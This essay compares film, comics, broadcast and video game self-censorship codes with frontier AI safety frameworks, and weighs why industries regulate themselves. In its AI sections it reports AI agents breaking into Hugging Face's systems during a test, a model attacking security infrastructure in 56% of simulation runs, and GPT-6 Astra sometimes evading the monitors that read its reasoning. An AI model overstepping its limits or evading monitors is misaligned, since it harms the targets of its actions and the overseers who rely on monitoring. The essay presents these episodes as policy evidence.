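# What film, comics and video game self-censorship codes teach about voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

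## What entertainment codes and frontier AI safety frameworks are

Self-regulation means that a company or industry body sets rules and applies them to itself, whether or not a government threat prompted it. The American entertainment industries have practised it for about a century. Film studios, comics publishers, broadcasters and video game companies each agreed on limits to what they would sell, or on labels to guide buyers, and each set up an office to apply the rules. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have done something similar by publishing policies on how they will test new models for the ability to cause severe harm and what they will do if they find it. These policies are usually called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day.

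The oldest of these AI policies is three years old. The film code lasted 38 years and the comics code more than half a century. Both have ended, so researchers can study them from start to finish.

### Codes, seals and ratings

A content code is an industry's written list of what its products may not contain or may not present approvingly. The Comics Code of 1954 had many rules of the first kind, including bans on vampires, werewolves, and the words "horror" and "terror" in titles. The film Production Code also banned some content outright, but much of it concerned how films presented their subjects. For example, a film could show a murder but could not encourage the audience to side with the murderer.

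A seal is a mark that an industry body gives to a product it has reviewed and approved, such as the one comics publishers printed on their covers. A rating is a label for the audience a product suits. An R on a film or an M on a game is a warning to parents, and adults remain free to buy. Reviewers who grant or refuse a seal end up bargaining over scripts and drawings, while a ratings office can in principle let every product through and only sort them by audience.

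Most of the historical evidence comes from five schemes.

| Scheme | Start | End | Body in charge | What it issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film Production Code | 1930 | 1968 | Production Code Administration, an office of the studios' trade association | Seal |
| Film ratings | 1968 | Still running | Classification and Rating Administration, an office of the same association | Rating |
| Comics Code | 1954 | 2011 | Comics Code Authority, an office of the Comics Magazine Association of America | Seal |
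| Broadcasters' Television Code | 1952 | 1983 | National Association of Broadcasters | Seal |
| Video game ratings | 1994 | Still running | Entertainment Software Rating Board | Rating |

The studios adopted the Production Code in 1930 but did not open the office that granted seals until 1934. The last publishers using the Comics Code seal stopped in 2011, but nobody repealed the code. The broadcasters had a radio code before they had a television code.

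### How a frontier safety framework works

Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia as well as the specialist AI developers. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. Each company writes its own framework and applies it to its own models. No central body reviews every company's models against one text, as the Production Code Administration did with films.

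Three frameworks matter most here because their owners build the leading American models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, which dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a replacement was coming, but OpenAI was still applying the framework's existing thresholds in September.

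Each framework starts with a short list of dangers. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's list covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and the automation of research. Many common complaints about AI fall outside these lists. Anthropic, for instance, addresses misuse that is less than catastrophic in a separate usage policy.

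For each danger, the company then defines one or more capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen safeguards or halt training or release. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new weapon of that kind. OpenAI has two levels in each area, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added another type, Tracked Capability Levels, in an update to its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

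It is hard to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies give models question sets and simulated tasks and bring in experts to probe them, but no test score is itself the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. Its second, a year later, instead asked staff for an argument that the model was still far enough from the threshold. But in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

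Anthropic counts the current version of that research threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible main cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Double the pace would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

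On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's securities filing, which based the finding on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what the company had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People with good access to the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

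When a model crosses a threshold, the framework calls for safeguards. Some keep users from getting dangerous help, such as training the model to refuse, automatically filtering inputs and outputs, and tightening access for sensitive uses. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level.

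Anthropic's arrangement is looser than that. Its policy lists what the company plans to do regardless of anyone else in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second column unilaterally. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model past the research threshold, or if all its serious rivals can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Earlier versions contained a plainer promise to pause if safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

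The people who make decisions under frontier AI safety frameworks all work for the company or sit on its governing bodies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what it means for training and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind added a governance section this year. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and says it leaves much to internal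 judgement.

The public mostly gets documents. Companies publish a system card, a long account of tests and safeguards, when they release a major model. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August devotes more than sixty pages to the case that the company's models will not commit sabotage, including a review of that case by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The company may redact passages but must disclose that it has done so. If a report covers a model past the research threshold and the redactions would prevent an outside researcher from judging the conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller text and publish an assessment.

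Changing the rules is easy by comparison. At Anthropic, no outsider has to agree to a revision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company posts the new text with a log of changes by the day it takes effect. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind lists four since May 2024.

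*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The paper attributes much of the weakness to wording. Many companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and leave unclear who makes the final decision. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its text, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, most of these documents would have given a reader limited help in predicting what a company would do when it crossed a threshold.

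### One threshold, from test result to release

There is a fairly complete public record of how OpenAI applied its framework to the model GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. The relevant threshold was Critical for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

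On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and set automated monitors to watch the model's actions and written reasoning during training and testing.

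OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports more evidence from the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control.

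On 1 September OpenAI declared the threshold met. This required judgement, because the definition refers to many critical systems, while the published results concern a browser, its engine and an operating system. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, but the same loose wording would have let a less careful company argue that it had evidence from too few systems to decide.

The safeguards had to cover both criminals using the model and the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's agents had already done the latter earlier in the year, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then halted some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised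 requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59% for its predecessor. Filters outside the model had to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task, the older model tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but sets no number for those figures to meet. OpenAI judged that the safeguards met this standard and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while only a small group of testers had access to its strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release,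 also disclosed a result that counted against that judgment. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded, and it was better at controlling that reasoning than its predecessor. OpenAI went ahead because it believed Astra was less inclined to break rules.

In the three posts, OpenAI did not name the people who approved the release. The framework left the whole decision to the company, whereas a studio that wanted a seal in 1940 had to satisfy an office it shared with its competitors.

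### Four questions about any such code

Why do companies adopt a code that restricts what they can sell? Why do they obey it once obedience costs them money, as the weeks of delay presumably did for OpenAI? Does it serve the public, the industry as a whole, or a few firms at the expense of the others? And how does it end? It may end through abandonment, when members leave, ignore or replace it. Or it may end through drift, which is harder to see from outside because the office stays open and keeps issuing approvals while the rules, or the way it applies them, gradually weaken.

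## Why the film, comics and game industries wrote codes

The usual explanation is that each industry wrote rules so that a government would not. This is preemptive self-regulation, in which companies restrain themselves to make government regulation less likely or milder. In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie take roughly this view of films and games. They doubt that either industry would have regulated itself without mounting pressure from "government actors and public groups".

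Legislators can make a product illegal, while church leaders can only persuade people not to buy it. Companies also have their own reasons to accept a code. They may want to stop paying for the cuts that dozens of local censors demand, see a chance to hurt a rival, or believe that their critics are right.

Dates help to separate these motives. If a government threat explains a code, the code should follow the threat fairly soon. If companies acted only when customers or distributors turned away, the threat of a law was probably not the reason. Dates cannot separate two pressures that peak together, as happened in film at least once.

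### Film before 1930

American film censorship began with a 1907 Chicago ordinance that let the police chief review films before the public saw them. Theatre operators sued, partly because the ordinance gave the chief no standard for deciding what was immoral or obscene. An Illinois court answered that any "average person of healthy and wholesome mind" knew what those words meant. Pennsylvania (1911), Ohio and Kansas (1913), Maryland (1916) and many cities then copied Chicago, as Piepenburg recounts in *Not Yet Rated* (2018).

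The first voluntary review body appeared two years after Chicago's ordinance. According to *Comparing Regulatory Models* (Jacobs, 1996), a citizens' group in New York founded the National Board of Censorship in 1909, hoping to ward off government regulation by reviewing films itself, and liberally. Film companies helped pay for it. Its standards were looser than those of many official censors, and it did not stop the spread of state boards.

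The courts allowed states to censor films. Ohio's law permitted only films that a state board judged to be "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character", and the board charged a fee to review them. A distributor, the Mutual Film Corporation, argued that this burdened interstate commerce, gave censors legislative power without a clear standard, and violated freedom of speech. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three arguments. It held that showing films was "a business pure and simple, originated and conducted for profit", and so belonged with the theatre and the circus rather than the press. The justices also thought that films had a special power to corrupt, because they were attractive and because children watched them alongside adults. The Court was interpreting the free-speech clause of Ohio's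 constitution, but in practice film companies had no free-speech defence against state censors until the Court reversed its position in 1952.

In 1921 New York set up its own film censorship board. The next year the big film companies founded a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired President Harding's postmaster general, Will Hays, to run it. Digital History's *Film Censorship* counts 22 state legislatures that considered censorship bills in 1922. Cusumano and colleagues count more than a hundred bills in 44 states but don't give a year, so their figure is good evidence that the pressure was widespread, but not of when it occurred.

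So far the order of events fits preemption well, but which law the companies wanted to preempt is less clear. The film historian Richard Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, argues that the association worried most about antitrust law, because a few large companies were coming to control both the making and distribution of films. Besides working on film content, the association arbitrated trade disputes and drew up standard contracts with theatres.

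The film industry already faced official censors, so preemption only partly explains why it wrote a code. Seven states had censorship boards by the early 1920s. By Maltby's figures, more than 60% of American sales and nearly all foreign sales came from places with some form of official censorship, and each board could demand different cuts. A studio could therefore save money by following a sensible list of what to leave out, even if no legislature passed another censorship law.

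The association published such a list in 1927, the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls". It ruled out subjects such as nudity, drug trafficking and ridicule of the clergy, and called for care with others, such as safe-cracking, surgical operations and the flag. A committee had compiled the list from what state and foreign censors were already cutting, which suggests that the aim was to save money. Hays also suggested that dropping such material could "forestall the demand for further censorship" and help to get existing laws repealed, which was compatible with saving money.

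Many producers were not interested in the guidelines or in script review. Some sent the guidelines back with "Return to sender" scrawled on the envelope, and in 1929 producers submitted only 21% of their scripts for review. Maltby warns against concluding that they ignored the association altogether, since studios altered finished films before release to placate religious, civic or business groups.

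### The 1930 Code and the 1934 boycott

Sound made local censorship much more expensive. A censor could cut a scene from a silent film and leave the rest intact, but cutting a print of an early sound film put the voices out of sync with the pictures. Some 7,500 American theatres, more than half the total, installed sound in 1929. Producers began to ask Hays's staff for something firmer than advice. They also hoped for a more permissive code, reasoning that dialogue could delicately handle subjects that silent films had to avoid.

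The political threat grew in the same months. By the end of 1929 censors were ordering a record number of cuts, President Hoover was considering antitrust action, and legislators had introduced censorship bills in Congress and the states. The association adopted the Production Code in March 1930, but the timing alone does not show whether it was responding to the cost of cuts, to the bills or to both.

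The Code's form and procedure suggest that the industry was more anxious to be seen to have rules than to obey them. A studio that only wanted to save money on cuts could have taken private advice, so a published statement of moral principles is easier to explain as something meant for outsiders. The unpublished procedure for applying the Code was weak, because studios did not have to submit scripts and a jury of their own heads of production had the final say on whether a film complied.

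Maltby describes the association slowly tightening its enforcement of the Code, starting before Catholics threatened a boycott in 1934. In September 1931, after gangster films had provoked protests and calls for a congressional investigation, the association made studios submit their scripts. On 5 March 1933, with the banks closed and many people afraid that the whole industry was bankrupt, Hays called an emergency meeting of his board. Nearly forty religious and educational organisations had by then passed resolutions for federal regulation, and nobody knew what the new Roosevelt administration would do. The board signed a pledge to maintain standards. Soon afterwards, in its letters to studios, the association stopped recommending changes and started calling material "inadmissible". Piepenburg and Cusumano and colleagues both follow the standard account, in which the association enforced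 the Code only loosely until the boycott threat, but the threat cannot explain these earlier steps.

Yet fear of government did not always prevail. In August 1932, when audiences were shrinking, the film executive Joe Schenck told Hays that the public did not want "namby-pamby subjects". He said that if the association insisted on the spirit and letter of the Code, producers would drop it and put up with official censors in all the states. He was evidently more worried about losing audiences than about censorship.

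In April 1934 Catholic bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from films that offended "decency and Christian morality". The only sizeable boycott started in Philadelphia in late May and targeted Warner Bros., which owned many theatres there and was the last major studio resisting full application of the Code. Receipts reportedly fell by 40%. On 13 June the association's board renamed its review office the Production Code Administration, put a Catholic layman named Joseph Breen in charge and abolished the producers' jury. Within a month of the boycott, the member companies agreed not to release any film without the office's certificate, after resisting such terms for four years.

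But Breen, who helped plan the boycott, already worked for the association and had in effect been running its review of films since August 1933. He had plotted the Catholic campaign by letter with priests and publishers, and in March 1934 he drew up the plan to threaten boycotts in cities where one of the big companies owned many theatres. Maltby thinks Hays used Breen and his allies to get what he wanted from the studios without risking his own position.

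In a later essay, *More Sinned Against than Sinning* (2003), Maltby argues that the real danger to the industry was a law against block booking, the practice of selling films in bundles so that theatres had to take the bad ones to get the good ones. Independent theatre owners blamed block booking for the "sex-smut" on their screens and, with much of the Protestant press, wanted the federal government to regulate the industry. The Catholic campaigners did not want federal regulation, so by giving in to them on morals, the big companies could isolate their more dangerous critics and keep their profitable business practices.

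Maltby also calls the changes of 1934 "mainly cosmetic", which seems too strong given that the studios lost the right to judge their own films. But his account explains the dates better than the standard one. Fear of federal law had been pushing the association to tighten up since at least 1933, and the boycott explains why the last holdout gave in in June 1934 rather than a year later or never.

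Some of the people involved acted from conviction, but few of them made films. Daniel Lord, the Jesuit priest who drafted much of the Code, believed that films could become the greatest natural force for improving mankind. Irving Thalberg of MGM, who worked on a competing draft, believed that people "influence pictures far more than pictures influence people". In 1932 Breen reported that nobody in Hollywood cared about the Code. He was a hostile observer whose letters were virulently anti-Semitic, but Schenck's outburst that year suggests that he was at least partly right.

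### Comics and the hearings of 1954

Comics publishers wrote their code faster than the film studios had, although they faced a weaker threat from the federal government. Average monthly circulation of comics had grown from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953, according to the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). Children bought most of these copies, at ten cents each. By the spring of 1954, crime and horror titles made up about a fifth of the output.

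An earlier publishers' association had adopted a code in 1948, but it did not curb the comics that worried parents. The committee named the growing number of crime, horror and sexually suggestive titles as one of two striking changes in the business between 1945 and 1954.

The best-known critic of comics was Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who argued from his own case studies that they helped turn children into delinquents. Besides gore, he objected to what he saw as perversity in Wonder Woman's golden lasso and homosexuality in the partnership of Batman and Robin, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*. He told the Senate that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry", because the industry reached children at a much younger age. Most other experts disagreed with him about delinquency, according to Hastings's *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (2022).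 Another psychiatrist, Lauretta Bender, testified that she made Superman capes with her young patients and that the worst result was a few bumps.

Almost sixty years later the library scholar Carol Tilley went through Wertham's papers. By the end of the first day she was finding inconsistencies between his sources and his book, *Seduction of the Innocent*, she told Boing Boing (2013). In *Seducing the Innocent*, Tilley (2012) concluded that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". He had changed children's ages, distorted what they said and left out other likely causes of their troubles, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*. Some of the evidence she checked was unaltered, and her findings do not prove that comics were harmless. But they do mean that a campaign can force an industry to regulate itself, as comics publishers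 had to in 1954, even when much of the evidence behind it is bad.

A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York on 21 and 22 April and 4 June 1954. In the most famous exchange, Senator Estes Kefauver confronted William Gaines, publisher of Entertaining Comics (EC), with a cover that showed a woman's severed head, and they argued about whether the blood was in good taste. The major publishers then formed the Comics Magazine Association of America, which adopted the Comics Code on 26 October.

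Hastings cites press condemnation and the threat of federal legislation among the publishers' reasons. The threat was fairly mild. The subcommittee's chairman had opened the hearings by denying that its members were "blue-nosed censors", and the senators knew from the start that restricting comics might violate the First Amendment. Film companies had no First Amendment protection after *Mutual*. When the subcommittee reported in March 1955, it rejected "all suggestions of governmental censorship". It declined to propose even a federal law against tie-in sales, in which wholesalers bundled horror comics with respectable magazines so that newsdealers found them hard to refuse. It did promise to "watch with great interest" what the new association achieved. The comics blog Chris is on Infinite Earths quotes this passage in *Reggie and Me*.

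Publishers could not have known in October how gentle the report would be. The states were a more serious danger to them, and the code did not stop all of them from passing restrictions. After the report appeared, Connecticut banned the sale of crime and horror comics to anyone under eighteen, California outlawed tie-in sales of horror comics, and other states and towns passed restrictions too.

Comics publishers had a more immediate problem. Bad publicity was already reducing sales when the industry adopted its code, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. When Gaines gave up his five crime and horror titles, he told parents he was responding to their wishes, but Comics Forum (2013) attributes the decision to distributors who refused to carry his comics. He told his young readers it would be a "miracle" if the issue in their hands reached the newsstands.

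Some of Gaines's competitors must have been pleased to see horror banned, but the dates cannot show whether they had planned it. The association also tried hard to recruit Dell, the industry's sales leader, which makes more sense for a group that wanted public credibility than for one whose main aim was to shut out competition. Fear of losing sales and distribution is the motive that best fits the autumn of 1954. The hearings mattered a good deal, but probably more for the publicity than for the threat of legislation.

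### Games and the rating bill

The video game industry faced an explicit threat of legislation and responded within months. The games at issue included *Night Trap*, a 1992 release made from filmed footage of actors, and the violent *Mortal Kombat*. According to Associations Now's *How the ESRB Ratings System Changed Video Games Forever*, Nintendo was already censoring games for its consoles, while its rival Sega had introduced its own ratings.

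At a Senate hearing in December 1993, a senator warned that if the video game industry could not police itself, "then Congress will have to". Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a commission to set ratings, and he told the companies he would push it through unless they created their own system. The companies founded a trade association in April 1994 and took a proposal for a rating board to Congress in July, while console and computer game makers were still split over ratings. The Entertainment Software Rating Board opened in September.

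No other motive fits those dates nearly as well. Game companies faced nothing like the local censors that film companies did. Parents were complaining, but their complaints before the hearing had not led the companies to agree on a common system. Moral conviction is hard to believe as a motive because the industry went on selling the same kind of game with a label on it.

The rivalry between Sega and Nintendo helps to explain what the companies agreed on, but not when they agreed. Sega rated its games and Nintendo censored its own, so shops had no consistent standard for deciding what to sell to a child. A shared board solved that problem, and its use of labels rather than cuts was closer to Sega's approach than to Nintendo's. It also let developers make games for adults, who later became most of the market. Ratings were cheap too, as a company paid $500 and sent in a half-hour tape of the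 game's most graphic scenes. Film producers in 1932, by contrast, thought that the Code would lose them their audience. In 2014, after leaving Congress, Lieberman cited the game ratings as proof that self-regulation could be "highly effective".

AI developers today each have their own framework, much as Sega and Nintendo each had their own policy in 1993, a year before the game industry had a common system. The threat of a government commission explains why the game companies accepted that system, but not why each already had its own policy. Similarly, an AI framework is not necessarily a response to a particular bill.

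### Weak codes before strong ones

Both film and comics companies tried weak rules before they accepted strong ones. A film trade association that preceded Hays's had condemned pictures that pandered to "salacious curiosity", in language similar to Pennsylvania's censorship standards but vaguer. Many producers ignored the list of 1927 that came next, and the 1930 Code, with its jury of producers, followed. The comics code of 1948 gave way to a stricter one in 1954. By the end of that December, two months after publishers adopted the new code, its administrator had demanded changes to 5,656 drawings.

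The simplest explanation is that companies offer as little as they think will quiet their critics, and offer more when that fails. A weak code can make matters worse for them. Maltby argues that the 1930 Code exposed the studios to more criticism, because they had to keep defending themselves against a standard they had published. Jason Joy, who was applying the Code for the association, saw this within months and told the producer Darryl Zanuck that whether the public let the studios run their own business would depend largely on "how they believe we live up to our own promises". An AI company is in the same position when someone compares its conduct with an old version of its framework.

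The film studios somewhat exaggerated the contrast between weak self-censorship before 1934 and strong self-censorship afterwards. Their publicity that year presented the new regime as a sharp break with the past, to outmanoeuvre groups that still wanted federal regulation. But the Code had already reduced censors' cuts by 30–50% by the end of 1931.

The game industry never had a weak shared code. This may be because companies knew from Lieberman's bill exactly what would happen if they did too little, or because a real rating system was so small a burden that they had no need for a sham one. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

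If AI follows film and comics, companies might eventually accept stronger commitments than the vague wording of their current frameworks suggests. But the older codes grew stronger under commercial pressure, not simply with time. The film companies gave up their jury after Warner's theatres in Philadelphia lost customers, and Gaines gave up horror when distributors would not carry it.

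## How strong a threat of regulation must be

In 1954, comics publishers accepted a strict code, even though the senators they faced doubted that they could lawfully restrict comics. Forty years later, game companies faced a senator with a bill and agreed to put labels on boxes. The industry under the stronger threat accepted the weaker restraint, so companies don't simply restrain themselves in proportion to the threat. Economists have a more careful account of what a threat can achieve. They developed much of it to explain why polluters clean up before the law requires it, but little in the argument depends on pollution.

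A threat of regulation is credible when companies believe that the government will probably regulate them if they do nothing, and that it is less likely to if they restrain themselves. The second belief matters as much as the first, because a company that expects a law whatever it does has no reason to adopt a code first.

### The economic argument

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter and a regulator who bargain while a legislature may pass a stricter law. The polluter will accept any agreement that removes the threat of the law and costs less than the law's expected cost. If the law would cost the polluter 100 and has an even chance of passing, the polluter will agree to anything that costs less than 50. What the public gets depends on who bargains better, since a strong regulator can push for nearly 50, while a strong polluter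 can offer the least that the regulator will accept.

Companies can also act before anyone opens negotiations. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that campaigning for a law takes time and money. A company can clean up just enough that a law would no longer be worth the campaign, so the harder it is for citizens to organise, the less the company has to do. Using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, the paper finds that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat grew. But conservationists are also customers, employees and neighbours, who can put pressure on a company without any law, so the result fits preemption without proving that fear of regulation was the cause.

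*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) extended the argument from rules to enforcement, with the securities industry in mind, where industry bodies investigate their own members for fraud. A body that serves its members will investigate them less than customers would like. If a government agency can step in with its own investigations, the body will investigate more, but only enough to leave the agency no reason to do so. An outsider who sees an idle agency therefore can't tell from its inactivity alone whether its threat is prompting much of the industry body's enforcement or whether it poses no threat at all.

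Suppose a law would cost an industry 100, a mild code 10 and a strict code 40. The industry chooses the code with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of the code plus the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes.

| Threat | Choice | Cost of code | Chance of a law | Expected cost of the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | No code | 0 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Strong | Mild code | 10 | 20% | 20 | 30 |
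| Strong | Strict code | 40 | 5% | 5 | 45 |
| Weak | No code | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Weak | Mild code | 10 | 4% | 4 | 14 |

Under the strong threat the mild code wins. The strict code would nearly rule out a law, but it costs 30 more than the mild code and reduces the expected cost of the law by only another 15. Under the weak threat the mild code saves 6 and costs 10, so the industry adopts nothing. (The strict code would cost at least 40.)

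In both cases the mild code removes three-fifths of the chance of a law. If it always does, it pays for itself only when the chance of a law without a code is above one in six. The strict code is harder to bring about. If it always removes nine-tenths of the chance, as it does in the table, it never becomes cheaper than the mild code, however likely a law is. Even if a law were certain without a code, the two codes would each come to 50.

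Making the law harsher does make the strict code the cheapest option. If the law would cost 300 instead of 100 and still had an even chance of passing, the totals would be 150 with no code, 70 with the mild code and 55 with the strict one. With these numbers, campaigners who want a strict code should try to raise the cost of the threatened law rather than its chance of passing. In practice, raising the cost may lower the chance, since harsh bills are usually harder to pass.

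### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation treats an industry as if one person ran it. Radio in 1926 shows the problem with this. After the federal government lost its power to assign wavelengths, stations began switching to whichever wavelengths they liked, and in many places listeners could hear only babble. The National Association of Broadcasters asked all 536 stations to promise to keep to their old wavelengths and hours. *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (MacCarthy 1994) reports that only 150 made the promise. Order would have helped the industry, but a station that kept its promise could lose its audience to one that did not.

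A voluntary code can last even if some companies free-ride. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) modelled an industry that would face an emissions tax if it missed a shared target. They found that some companies would still gain by joining a voluntary scheme, even though others left the work to them.

Another assumption is that only a code can lower the chance of a law. In Glachant's *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003), that chance depends on lobbying. Suppose the industry in the table could spend 10 on lobbyists and cut the chance of a law from 50% to 15%. It would pay 25 in total, less than the 30 it would pay under the mild code, and its products would be no safer.

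*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials considered companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter law, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This supports the model in which a code makes regulation less likely, but a code can also backfire, as the film studios found when critics began holding them to the text of their 1930 code.

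A voluntary agreement between government and industry can be a sign that the threat of regulation was weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that officials may turn to such an agreement because political opposition has made a stronger measure impossible. An agreement therefore doesn't prove that the government had a credible threat.

Finally, the model includes no pressure on companies other than the threat of regulation. The comics publishers of 1954 stood to lose sales and distribution whatever the Senate did, and those losses can explain why they adopted a strict code when the threat of regulation was mild. AI companies may likewise adopt safeguards because business customers ask for them or because their own staff want them.

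### Children's advertising and cigarettes

Broadcasting is a good test of the argument because stations needed a federal licence, which always gave the government some power over them. Their early codes grew stronger roughly as the threat did. In January 1928 the association wrote a code to keep the new Federal Radio Commission out of programming. The code "not only had no teeth, but very soft gums", in a description that MacCarthy quotes. Ten years later, during the uproar over the radio play *War of the Worlds*, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the earlier agency, warned more bluntly: "If you can't police yourself, someone else will do it for you." The 1939 code had a committee to enforce it.

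The television code followed a milder threat. In May 1951 Senator William Benton introduced a bill to create a citizens' board that would report to Congress each year on how well broadcasters served the public. The association had set up a committee to consider a code in April, and the committee started drafting in July. The most a station could lose under the finished code was the right to display the seal.

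In 1974 the FCC noted evidence that commercials on children's television had a harmful effect, but declined to limit them because the broadcasters' association's code already capped them at nine and a half minutes an hour. The broadcasters had given up some advertising time and avoided a federal rule, as the model predicts for a mild code.

The FCC may not have been very close to acting, though. In 1963 it had proposed requiring every broadcaster to follow the advertising limits in the association's code. The industry complained to Congress, and the House passed a bill to forbid such rules. The Senate never passed it, but the FCC dropped its plan anyway. After that experience, the FCC had reason to welcome a voluntary limit in 1974, even if it would have preferred a binding one. The 1963 proposal also shows another way a code can backfire, since the association's code gave the FCC a ready-made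 rule that the industry had already called reasonable.

By contrast, the association did not change its code on cigarettes, which brought in 10% of all broadcast advertising revenue in the 1960s, even as evidence mounted that smoking was harmful. Congress eventually banned cigarette commercials from television, and MacCarthy suggests that the ban was "perhaps" a result of the association's failure to act.

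He may be right, but the broadcasters did not necessarily miscalculate. Suppose a law would cost 100, as in the example, and only a code costing 80 would satisfy Congress. The code would be worth adopting only if it cut the chance of a law by more than 80 percentage points. Otherwise, the industry does better to wait for the law and collect the revenue in the meantime. Even a strong threat will not persuade an industry to adopt a code that costs nearly as much as the law.

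AI companies could face either a small or a large sacrifice. Hiring an outside auditor is a small one, like the advertising minutes that broadcasters gave up in children's programmes. Holding back a company's best model while rivals sell theirs is much closer to giving up cigarette advertising.

### The White House commitments of 2023

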